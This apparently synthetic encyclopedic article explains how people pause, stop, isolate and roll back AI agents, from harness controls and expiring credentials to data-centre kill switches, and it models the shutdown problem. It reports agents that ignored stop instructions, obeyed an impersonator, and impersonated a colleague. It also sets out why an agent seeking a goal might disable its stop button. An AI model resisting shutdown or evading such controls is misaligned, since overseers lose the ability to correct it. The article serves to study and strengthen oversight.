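# Human intervention in AI systems, and the shared tools and rules for controlling them

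## What it means to intervene in an AI system

Human intervention in an AI system is any action by which a person changes what a running system is doing or undoes what it has done. Examples include rejecting a wrong answer and cutting the power to a data centre. For most of its history, intervening in machines was a concern for the engineers of trains, aircraft and factory equipment, who fitted them with brakes, manual controls and stop buttons. It now concerns software too, because companies give work to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps. An agent can read mail, edit files, run programs or send money, often while nobody is watching.

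Whether people can interrupt an AI system depends on the model, the ordinary software and computers around it, and who has permission to act. Operators lose control when the system acts outside what they intend and they cannot promptly stop it. This can happen in mundane ways. If a company's payment agent sends money to the wrong accounts over a weekend while the only employee with the password is on a plane, the company has lost control of the agent for that weekend.

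### How an agent works, and where a person can step in

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its invoices. The agent reads emailed bills, checks them against the company's orders, updates supplier records and pays through the company's bank. A fraudster sends a forged email claiming that a supplier has changed banks. The agent copies the new account number into the supplier's record and starts paying the fraudster.

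The agent runs in a loop. *Trustworthy agents*, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the cycle as plan, act, observe, adjust and repeat, until the agent finishes the task or needs a person's input. In each turn of the invoice agent's loop, a program collects the standing instructions, the open invoices and a record of the steps so far, and sends them to the model as text. The model returns text that includes a tool call, a structured request to pay a certain sum to a certain account. The program checks the request against its permission rules. If the request passes, the program contacts the bank with a credential, a digital key that identifies the company to the bank. It then adds the bank's reply to the record and starts the next turn.

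So the model only produces text, and everything that reaches the outside world passes through the program around it. Engineers call this program the harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, divides the whole arrangement into eight layers, each of them a place where people make decisions:

- the choice of model
- the connection to the model's supplier
- the text that goes into the model
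- the tools
- the permission rules
- the sequence of the loop, including limits on its length
- the saved record of the work
- the interface through which people start, watch and interrupt the agent

The finance manager could therefore remove the payment tool, lower the agent's payment limit, cap the number of turns or press a stop button. She could also add a guardrail, software that checks a system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those that break a rule.

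Some of these places are more dependable than others. Withdrawing the bank credential works regardless of what the model outputs. Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window only adds a word to the model's input, so whether the agent stops depends on how the model responds.

### From rejecting one payment to shutting everything down

In rough order from mildest to strongest, the forms of intervention are these:

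| Form | What a person does | With the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Rejects or replaces one decision of the system | The bookkeeper rejects a payment |
| Redirection | Gives new instructions and lets the work go on | She tells the agent to leave out suppliers with new bank details |
| Slowing down | Limits the rate or size of the system's actions | The finance manager allows ten payments an hour |
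| Pause | Halts the loop but keeps its state, so that it can resume | The agent stops, and its list of paid and unpaid invoices survives |
| Takeover | Assumes direct control of the task | The bookkeeper pays the urgent bills by hand |
| Isolation | Cuts the system off from other systems | The IT department withdraws the bank credential |
| Emergency shutdown | Rapidly halts the system or the resources it runs on | The IT department ends every process of the agent |
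| Rollback | Returns files, accounts or systems to their state before the system changed them | The company restores the supplier records from Sunday night |

The press and several bills call emergency shutdown a "kill switch". Rollback is listed last because it undoes past changes, but people may need it after any of the other interventions.

Products on the market do not always offer the full range of interventions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others, which act on their own, had no documented way, and some business platforms could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The review did not test the products, so some may have undocumented stop controls, and some documented controls may not work.

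Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervention" more narrowly, for a temporary change after which the automation takes over again. This excludes shutdowns, which end the process and force a restart, and reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. His example is the automatic brake assistant in trucks, which can brake when a car merges closely in front. Some drivers switch it off where this happens and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time would avoid that. Herrmann calls a system intervenable if one interface gives people the ways of observing and acting that they need to intervene successfully.

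He sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they demand, with one version for continuous control, such as driving, and another for decisions about separate cases. Invoices are separate cases, and for them the levels run as follows:

1. Reject a decision and let the system resume later. The bookkeeper holds a payment until the supplier confirms its account number.
2. Reject or modify the decision in the current case. She types in the right number.
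3. Change data, thresholds or rules for the current case. She lowers the sum above which this invoice needs a second signature.
4. Change parameters or rules in order to explore the effect. She tries a stricter fraud threshold to see whether it would have caught the payment.
5. Change parameters or rules for certain types of future case. She holds payments to all suppliers with new bank details for the next two weeks.
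6. Influence several interdependent cases while watching for side effects. She holds a group of payments, knowing that some of those suppliers will stop delivering.

A more forceful intervention does not always take more effort. Shutting everything down is very disruptive but takes little planning, while a level 5 hold disrupts little but requires somebody to work out which payments to hold. Herrmann argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop because the restart is costly, and let a faulty process run instead, which is a good reason to build the middle options. If the bookkeeper corrects the same error every week, though, the company should reconfigure the agent. Herrmann derived the taxonomy from a psychological theory of how people plan and monitor their work. He did not test it on users, and he knows of no complete intervention interface that could be used for such a test.

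### Approving, watching and reviewing

People can oversee an AI agent's actions before, during or after they happen. An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's consent before acting. While the agent works, a person can watch it and stop it if necessary. Afterwards, someone can review the record and correct what went wrong.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four degrees of human involvement that correspond to these choices. In the first, a person directs and approves every step. In the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. In the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. In the fourth, a person only observes, perhaps through a later audit. IMDA published the framework in January and in May added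 case studies and guidance on agents from outside suppliers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

IMDA counts payments among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring approval. But a bookkeeper who has to approve two hundred invoice payments a day, one at a time, may stop reading the requests. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, makes this worse when the first hundred and ninety were fine. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, so its coding agent offers a mode in which the user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan before anything happens. For invoices, the bookkeeper would approve Monday's payment run as one list. This would make the total easier to check, but would probably make a single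 altered account number harder to notice.

Watching also has limits. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents and found that users of five could not easily step in between giving the task and receiving the result. Reviewing the work afterwards takes the least attention, and it suits tasks where people can reverse mistakes, such as an invoice filed in the wrong folder.

### The conditions for a working intervention

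All these controls are meant to provide what engineers call interruptibility. A conference of researchers, AI companies and government institutes in Singapore in May 2026 led to a definition under which an agent is interruptible if human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point, and it cannot tamper with the mechanisms they use.

For an intervention to succeed in an actual incident, six conditions must hold. Someone must notice the problem, have the authority to intervene, and act in time. The command must reach every relevant copy of the system, and the system must comply or be unable to prevent the intervention. Someone must also be able to undo the damage. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). These figures are only an illustration, and real failures often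 share a cause, but they show why a good stop button alone does little to ensure success.

A payment to a fraudster is hard to notice because it looks like any other invoice payment. The company's books show the bill as paid, and the first sign of trouble may be a phone call from the supplier three weeks later. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) discuss far larger disasters in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but their analysis of off switches also applies to small ones. They point out that the volume and speed of automated decisions limit what people can inspect, and that nobody has to understand a fault fully before acting on it. For example, an automatic rule could hold any large payment to an account number less than a week old.

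The bookkeeper who takes the supplier's call may have no right to stop anything. Even if she does, she may not use it. Herrmann expects many employees to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects them when they do. If the same agent also pays wages and tomorrow is payday, her manager has a strong reason not to shut it down, even though the company has full authority to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this dependence on the agent as a weakness in control that a tested manual fallback reduces. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, holds a similar view. He thinks that even where a kill switch is easy to build, the harm a shutdown would do to a company's operations and competitive position discourages companies from using it.

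Liu notes that agents can carry out long chains of actions faster than people can inspect them. Agents are also working alone for longer. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models and found that the longest unbroken runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. An agent making one payment a minute could make 45 payments in that time before anyone checked.

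A stop command also has to reach everything that needs to stop. The company may run several copies of the agent, and each may have handed part of its work to subagents, which are further agents that work in parallel. Closing the one on the bookkeeper's screen leaves the rest running, and no command to the agent can recall payment orders already in the bank's queue. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, has no central machine to switch off.

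The system then has to stop. Liu describes an agent called OpenClaw that kept deleting a security researcher's inbox despite explicit instructions to stop. An agent can acknowledge such an instruction and still continue the task in its next tool calls. One safeguard is corrigibility, which means that the system does not resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. The other is to place the control where the agent cannot affect it, for instance at the bank, which can refuse the credential. Such a control should also fail closed, meaning that it blocks action by default when a safety check or its connection breaks. For example, it should hold payments if the fraud check goes offline.

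Stopping an agent does not undo the damage it has already done. The company can restore its supplier records in minutes, but it needs the help of two banks, and perhaps a court, to recover the money. Restarting the agent can also do harm. If the stop arrives after the bank has sent a payment but before the agent has recorded it, the agent will find the invoice open when it resumes and pay it again. Liu proposes a practical test, under which an agent interrupted halfway should not repeat destructive actions, lose track of what has already happened or carry on without fresh authorisation. An intervention that fails only the last condition is still worth making because it prevents the next wrong payment.

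### Why the controls lie in several hands

One company rarely has all the knowledge, authority and technical means needed to intervene. The supplier whose payment went to the wrong account may be the first to know, but has no way to stop the agent. The company that deployed the agent can pause it and withdraw the credential, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's developer can cut off the company's access, but cannot tell a wrong account number from a right one. The owner of the computers can switch them off, but may not know what runs on them. Only the banks can try to recall the money.

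Staufer and colleagues found the same division across the market. Nearly all the agents they studied rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, while other companies supply the harness, the tools and the setting. With business platforms, the provider cannot foresee every use, and the customer has no view into the model. The software may also run on a machine that belongs to none of the suppliers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, which runs on the user's computer.

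Rules can settle in advance who must do what. IMDA advises organisations to specify each party's duties in their contracts and to check whether a supplier's product gives them enough control. Under the Singapore conference's principle, whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs is responsible for reversing its effects, whether that is the deployer, the platform or both. Some duties are already law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override or stop high-risk systems.

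Shared tools address the technical half of the problem. Anthropic argues that open protocols, which are common technical rules for how models connect to tools and data, let engineers build security in once instead of patching each deployment separately. Anthropic created the most widely used of these protocols and so has an interest in the argument, but the same reasoning applies to stopping agents. A firm with agents from five suppliers may have five different stop procedures to learn, and will probably not rehearse any of them. Liu adds that institutions without strong engineering teams may have to depend on hosted systems that they can hardly inspect or modify, and recommends open components that they could examine and adapt.

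## How stop, pause and undo mechanisms are built

Engineers build the controls around an AI agent mostly from parts that banks, cloud companies and factories have used for decades, such as keys that expire, spending limits and backups. Unlike earlier systems, an agent composes its own requests, so nobody can list in advance everything it will try. Tests can show that a control blocks what its designers meant it to block, but not that a company has installed it or that someone will use it in time.

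### Why the controls sit outside the model

Telling an agent in its standing instructions to stop on command is no more dependable than typing "stop" into its chat window. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) therefore argues that stopping must depend on controls outside the agent's reach.

An agent can also obey too readily. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the name of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. A control outside the model can require a password or a signed command, so copying the owner's name would not be enough to use it.

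In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) worked out this separation for embodied agents, which control robots or other physical equipment. Their agent can only propose an action. A separate layer of software checks whether the robot may use the required ability in its current surroundings, checks the details of the action against the rules, and then allows the action, modifies it, denies it or refers it to a person. Modifying an action lets the work continue within tighter limits. For example, the layer can let a robot grasp an object near people, but with less force and at a lower speed.

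The researchers prove that no request reaches the robot without passing both checks, but the proof assumes that the checks are the only route from the agent to the equipment. A company has to make sure of that itself. If the invoice agent has a payment tool with checks and also a web browser logged in to the bank, it can move money without passing the checks, and the proof does not apply.

### Permission that runs out

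A careful company gives the agent a separate key instead of the finance manager's login. The key works only for suppliers already on file and only up to a set amount, such as 5,000 euros a payment. The company can then revoke the key without locking out the manager, and any mistake the agent makes before then costs less.

If the agent passes work to subagents, each of them should get a key derived from the agent's own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' technical permissions to legal authority, describes how revoking one key also invalidates every key derived from it, all the way down the chain. The weak point is timing, because a bank will still accept a copy of a revoked key until the revocation reaches it.

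A company can stop an agent without sending it a message if the agent's permission expires unless renewed. Suppose an agent that makes payments uses a key that lasts ten minutes, and a server under the company's control renews it. To stop the payments, the company stops renewing the key. This works even if the network is down or everyone has forgotten the machine the agent runs on. A stop command is faster when it arrives, but the expiring key guarantees that payments stop within ten minutes of the last renewal, so it makes sense to have both. The drawback of expiring keys is that a broken renewal server halts every agent, including those working properly.

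### Approval gates and authority modes

Some actions should not go ahead on a key alone. Qin and colleagues let the operator choose among five authority modes, which settle when a person comes in:

- **Approval-required:** a person confirms each action before it starts.
- **Approval-on-escalation:** a person confirms only high-risk actions.
- **Interrupt-enabled:** a person can pause or stop the agent at any time.
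- **Takeover-enabled:** a person can assume direct control.
- **Review-only:** a person inspects the record afterwards.

IMDA's four degrees of human involvement form a single scale from close control to observation. They also distinguish between being able to stop the agent and being able to take over its task. Stopping the agent requires only a button, while taking over requires working manual controls and someone who can use them.

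An approval given at the start can go out of date. In the researchers' worked example, a robot has permission to fetch an object in a shared workspace, but a person then walks into its zone. The software layer pauses the robot, passes the decision to a human supervisor and lets it resume once the area is clear.

The program should also tie an approval to the exact request the person saw, though this helps only if the person reads the request before approving it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a model generates each request from scratch, so a second attempt can differ from the first in wording and content. If the bookkeeper approves a payment of 900 euros and the connection drops, the program should resend the stored request instead of asking the model for a new one.

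### Limits on steps and spending

Limits work even when nobody notices a fault. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a research system that ran for eleven days while two of its four agents passed messages back and forth in a loop. Every health check passed, and the operators found out from a $47,000 invoice. The fault is easy to reproduce, and Hemingway did so with a simulated agent that calls a paid tool five times a second and never stops on its own. A cap of 50 steps ends the loop after ten seconds.

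The number of steps is a poor measure of harm, though. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A step cap would have shortened the wait but probably wouldn't have prevented either change. For the invoice agent, a daily limit on the total paid, or on the number of suppliers whose bank details change, would protect more than a limit on turns.

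### What failing closed costs

Any of these controls can break, so the designer has to decide what happens when one does. Hemingway recommends failing closed, but in his first example the agent looks up a stop flag before each step and runs if the flag is missing. Wang and colleagues found a related fault in the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model supplier's content filter cut off the agent in charge, and the harness returned a final answer that no agent had produced, where a harness that failed closed would have reported an error.

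But failing closed means that a broken check stops all the work that depends on it. If the fraud check works 99.9 per cent of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year, and payments have to wait until it is back. With five such checks in a row, each failing independently, the agent is stopped for about 44 hours a year. Staff who lose that much time to false stops will look for a way to turn the checks off.

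Stopping is not always safe either. Perez describes how automatic shutdown systems in chemical plants commonly respond to a loss of power or signal by moving the plant to a safe state. Engineers have to work out that state and the order of steps beforehand, because an abrupt halt can cause the release it was supposed to prevent. An agent's designers can likewise choose a default for each kind of action. If the fraud check is offline, for example, the invoice agent could keep reading and filing bills and hold only the payments.

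### Pausing, isolating and ending a running agent

The harness pauses an agent by saving the agent's instructions, the record of its steps and a list of the requests it has sent, then starting no new turn. When the pause takes effect depends on where the program checks for it. Hemingway's loop checks between steps, so a tool call already under way finishes first.

Machinery safety standards, which Perez cites, distinguish two kinds of stop that also apply here. An immediate stop cuts the power at once, while a controlled stop brings the machine to rest under control before cutting the power. For the invoice agent, an immediate stop means killing the process at whatever point it has reached. A controlled stop means completing or cancelling the current payment, recording the result, cancelling anything scheduled for later and then shutting down. The controlled stop leaves the accounts in better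 order, but an immediate stop is better when every further second does harm.

Isolation cuts a program's connections but leaves it running, which preserves the contents of its memory for investigators. Perez notes that a program that loses one tool may retry or use another, so isolation has to cover every connection. Some isolation products do not rely on the agent's own computer. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) says its Sentry system monitors agents from a separate layer of hardware and contains threats within milliseconds.

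After an operator ends a process, somebody can start the program again on another server, and some hosting systems restart crashed programs automatically. The operator therefore also has to disable automatic restarts and withdraw the program's credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

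Qin and colleagues tested their layer in 1,000 randomised simulation trials. It intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. No request bypassed the checks, so the checks must have let the rest through. When conditions changed mid-task, the robot carried on unsafely in 22.2 per cent of cases with the layer, compared with 100 per cent without it, and 90.7 per cent of recoveries succeeded. The layer also detected 61.3 per cent of violations in progress, but the researchers had set the simulation's average detection rate at 60 per cent, so this figure doesn't show how many violations a monitor on a real robot would detect. Automated monitors do miss some misbehaviour in practice, which is a reason to have limits that work without an alarm.

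### How much an agent does before it stops

A simple multiplication gives the exposure, meaning the number of actions that agents take before a stop takes effect:

actions before the stop = agents × actions per second × delay in seconds

One hundred agents that each act every ten seconds take ten actions a second in total. They would take 18,000 actions if stopping them took 30 minutes (10 × 1,800 seconds), compared with 100 if it took ten seconds. A half-hour delay is realistic, since Axios reports that OpenAI's responders have 30 minutes to identify an alarm as false before they must pause the activity.

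The delay in stopping an AI system includes the time to notice the problem, decide to act, deliver the command and end the work. Speeding up only the last step achieves little. If a system takes ten actions per second, and noticing and deciding take 30 minutes, cutting the stop itself from ten seconds to ten milliseconds prevents only about 100 of 18,100 actions. Stopping within milliseconds helps mainly where software also detects the problem and makes the decision.

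The other controls also limit exposure. Halving the number of agents or their speed halves it. A key that expires after ten minutes limits the delay to ten minutes for any action that needs the key, so the agents can take at most 6,000 such actions. An allowance sets a limit that does not depend on the delay. If each of the hundred agents may make 20 payments before a person renews its allowance, together they can make at most 2,000.

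The formula weights all actions equally, though most do no harm. If one action in a hundred is a payment, the 18,000 actions include 180 payments, which matter far more to the company than thousands of file reads. The formula also assumes a fixed number of agents. If the agents start subagents during the delay, the exposure grows faster.

### Undoing what an agent has done

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, separates three kinds of rollback. A system can restore its own stored facts, compensate for a half-finished task, or undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. The survey found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that undoing outside effects was rarer still. One reason is that a system can't roll back an action unless it recorded what the action changed at the time.

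The simplest way to prepare for an undo is to save a snapshot. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for agent software, saves one before every destructive action, which would let the company recover a folder of supplier records that the agent deleted. Rewinding the chat would not recover the folder. As *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains, removing turns from the model's input undoes neither a change to a file nor a request already sent. Saved checkpoints of files and running programs restored the local state in cases where rewinding the chat had failed. A complete rollback also has to clean the agent's memory. Otherwise, the agent could still read the fraudster's account number from its notes after the company has restored the right one in its supplier records.

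Engineers can prepare a compensating action for each step of a task and run these actions in reverse order if the task fails. This is the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. *POLAR* (2026) describes recent systems that apply it to agents. Suppose an agent has created a supplier record, placed an order and paid a deposit. To back out, it asks for the deposit back, cancels the order and then deletes the record. If it deleted the record first, it would lose the details it needs for the other two steps.

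A restored agent may go wrong again in the same way. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate the logs of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The model judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them, and that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy the restored agent would have followed again. Nobody reran the agents to check, and nearly all the tasks were research questions with few effects on the outside world, so the figures are at best a rough guide for agents that spend money. They do suggest that a restored agent also needs a correction. *AgentRewind* (2026) partly addresses this by restoring the agent's context and environment together and giving the agent information from its previous attempts before it continues.

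Restarting also risks paying the same invoice twice. Payment systems usually prevent duplicates by attaching a unique key to each request and refusing a second request with the same key. Wang and colleagues warn that this can fail with agents, because the model may rewrite the request and the key may then no longer match. For invoices, the harness can easily avoid this problem by deriving the key from the invoice number instead of the model's text.

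### Holding what cannot be undone

*POLAR* explains that in classical planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. Payments, messages and deletions often cannot be reversed. A payment is returned only if the recipient or a bank cooperates. A company can apologise for an email but cannot take it back once someone has read it, and a file deleted without a backup is lost. Such actions therefore have to be controlled before they happen. Like IMDA, *Parallax* recommends requiring human approval for them, because snapshots of the company's own computers do not cover outside systems.

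A less demanding method is to let the agent finish its part and hold the result in a queue. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that holding external actions for checks before release reduced irreversible mistakes. A payment order is easy to cancel while it waits in the queue. The same method works for emails sent after a delay and for deleted files kept in a recovery folder for a month.

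The length of the hold matters as much as the speed of the stop. Take the hundred agents again and suppose that every action is a payment:

| Hold before release | Payments gone when the stop comes after 30 minutes | Payments still in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 18,000 |

The stop command must freeze the queue of held payments as well as the agents, or the payments will still be sent on schedule. The queue should also be kept where the agents cannot release anything from it.

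A hold also delays every legitimate payment. A supplier may not notice the delay, but a customer expecting an instant refund will. The hold helps only if someone discovers the problem before it ends. In the forged-email case, the first sign of trouble was a phone call three weeks later, and no company can hold every payment that long. But it could hold the first payment to a changed account until someone has called the supplier on the old number.

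### Who holds the switches above the agent

If the company cannot stop its agent, or does not know that it is running, others can intervene at levels further from the task. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes possible interventions at every level from the software down to the physical infrastructure. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Each level also offers both precise and blunt actions. For example, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or shut down the whole facility.

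Perez lists six places where people can halt a running agent, who usually controls each of them, and what a halt there leaves untouched. Together the two analyses give roughly this picture:

| Level | Who usually holds the switch | Precise action | Blunt action | What it disrupts or misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and accounts | The company using the agent, or the service, such as a bank | Block one credential | Block all of the company's agents | The agent may still have other tools |
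| The agent's server | The company or its cloud provider | End one process | Shut down the server | Other programs on the server stop; the agent can start again elsewhere |
| The model service | The model's provider | Close one customer's account | Withdraw the model from everyone | Other customers lose service; requests already issued go ahead |
| The network | The network's operator | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses | Unrelated traffic stops; programs keep running locally |
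| The chips | The data centre, or in some proposals the chip maker or a regulator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre | Everyone else's work on those chips stops |
| The power supply | The data centre or the electricity company | Cut power to one machine | Cut power to the site | The logs needed to investigate may be lost |

The owner of an AI system can cut off one group of users only if it can tell them apart from the rest. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, Perez reports, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

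For this reason, Feldgoise and colleagues want whoever orders a shutdown to match the mechanism to the incident. That person needs to know where the incident originates, which measure will halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Blocking an account or address may be enough to stop a criminal who uses a commercial model through an ordinary account. Stopping an agent that has escaped containment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination between their owners.

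Data centres could also have controls that restrict some computing without shutting everything down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches for individual chips, limits on the connections between chips, and ways to classify running jobs from external measurements. Limiting the connections would make it harder to use thousands of chips as one machine, without interrupting smaller jobs. Classifying jobs would help an operator choose which ones to stop without reading customers' data.

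At the largest scale, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that accidents and adversaries need different mechanisms. For accidents, such as automated systems driving one another into a spiral, he proposes circuit breakers installed in advance that trip automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on stock exchanges. Against an AI system that works to undermine human control, he proposes steps that somebody authorises one at a time. These start with closer monitoring and targeted isolation, go on to shutting down networks and denying computing power, and end with shutting down electricity and production. He accepts that the last step would itself do catastrophic damage and reserves it for preventing something worse. The framework exists only on paper, and nobody can fully test its most drastic steps. Officials will hesitate to shut down a power grid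 that keeps hospitals running, so backup supplies of electricity, food and medicine make those steps more usable.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, proposed applying expiring permission to hardware. An advanced AI chip would contain a security module and would work only with a valid operating licence. The licence would expire periodically, and the module would need a new key to keep the chip running. If the issuer refused to renew the licence, the chip would stop without anyone having to find it or send it a command. This would matter most for chips in places where a regulator cannot send an inspector.

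Unless its designers added finer controls, such a licence would stop everything on the chip, including the hospital's software as well as the runaway agent. It would also fail closed on a very large scale, so a fault at the issuer could halt healthy data centres. Whoever controlled the keys would have great power over everyone who depends on the chips. Chips already sold without the module would be unaffected.

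Making a chip's operation depend on a licence was still a proposal in the autumn of 2026. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none in force that covers the computing hardware. Export controls govern who may acquire the chips, but not how the buyer operates them. Design work has continued, and Perez quotes a 2025 paper by James Petrie and Onni Aarne on firmware, the software built into a device, that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Axios reported in September 2026 that versions of the technology already exist. According to CNAS, however, they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips carry the mechanism. NVIDIA's Sentry uses separate hardware to contain agents, and does not require a licence for a chip to operate.

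### "There is no single plug"

Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so companies can turn off individual servers but, as Axios points out, there is no single plug. This common objection to kill switches rules out any plan that relies on one button, but people can still stop an agent by removing something it needs. An agent needs a model that responds, a program that carries out the model's requests, credentials that other systems accept, and chips with power. Removing one of these permanently disables that agent, and removing one temporarily gives people time to find the others. The hard part is coordinating the organisations that control them.

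The objection is much stronger for open-weight models. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can cut off one customer or all of them. Once others have downloaded the trained parameters, the developer can stop offering the model and improve the next version, but it cannot recall, correct or even count the copies. They keep working even if the developer goes out of business.

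Controls at the other levels can still stop some uses of a copied model, because a copy does nothing until somebody runs it. If it runs in a rented data centre, the cloud provider can close the account. If it attacks other computers over the internet, network operators can block the addresses it uses. The largest models need a lot of hardware, which makes them easier to find than a small model on an office computer. When an agent built on a copied model tries to pay or send something, the bank or email company can refuse, as with any other agent. But these measures stop only particular uses and don't affect other copies. The developer, the cloud provider and the bank cannot stop someone who runs a copy on their own computer with no outside accounts, and a chip licence would help only if that computer had a chip that required one.

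Copies of a model also make it harder to decide when to restore service. Gruetzemacher separates containing an incident from removing its cause, and warns that lifting the containment too early brings the problem back. Engineers can check every machine before restoring service if the model exists only on its developer's servers, but if thousands of people have downloaded it, they can check only the machines they know about.

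## Mathematical models of a machine that can be switched off

Controls outside the AI model are more dependable if the agent has no reason to get around them. Since about 2015, researchers have used mathematical models to work out when an AI agent has such a reason and how a designer could remove it. In these models, the agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Saying that the agent "prefers" one outcome to another means only that it gives the first a higher utility, and does not imply that it has feelings.

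### Why a goal can favour avoiding shutdown

Suppose the invoice agent scores one point for each invoice it pays and has 100 invoices left. It estimates a 10 per cent chance that the IT department will stop it halfway. If it does nothing about this, its expected score is 95 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50). If disabling the stop button takes as long as paying one invoice, the expected score rises to 99, so the agent disables the button. It does this even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it has to be running to pay invoices or do almost any other task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the point with a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

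The argument depends on what else the agent values. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent can have many goals, and that some, such as respect for human wishes, may count against resisting shutdown. In the example, a five-point penalty for touching the button would lower the score for disabling it to 94 and reverse the result.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, doubt that penalties for deception are enough. An agent that would gain from deceiving its programmers still has an incentive to find a method that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to a cooling element added to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. They would rather design an agent that never has an incentive to resist.

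### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to design an agent that will let a person switch it off, by making it unsure of what people want. The agent can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. Only the person knows U, but the agent aims to make the outcome as good for her as possible.

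A person who makes no mistakes allows the action when U is positive and switches the agent off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative case replaced by zero, written E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the agent can only choose between the plain average, E[U], and the zero it gets by switching itself off. The difference is what it gains by letting her decide:

gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

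Suppose an invoice is genuine with probability 0.6 and forged with probability 0.4. Paying it is worth +10 to the company if it is genuine and −10 if it is forged, so paying at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent first asks a bookkeeper who can tell the difference, she approves the invoice only if it is genuine. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than paying at once.

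The agent's gain from letting a person decide is never negative, because a person who knows U will stop only bad actions. The gain is positive whenever the agent gives some probability to both a good and a bad result. The agent has no reason to avoid the off switch, since the person's use of it is evidence that the action was bad, whereas a shutdown caused by lightning would not be.

The incentive vanishes as the agent becomes certain:

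| Probability that the invoice is genuine | Value of paying at once | Value of asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A designer can't simply make the agent extremely unsure to strengthen its deference, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that an agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding more uncertainty reduces that value, and the loss is larger when the agent has many actions to choose from.

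### When the person or the agent is wrong

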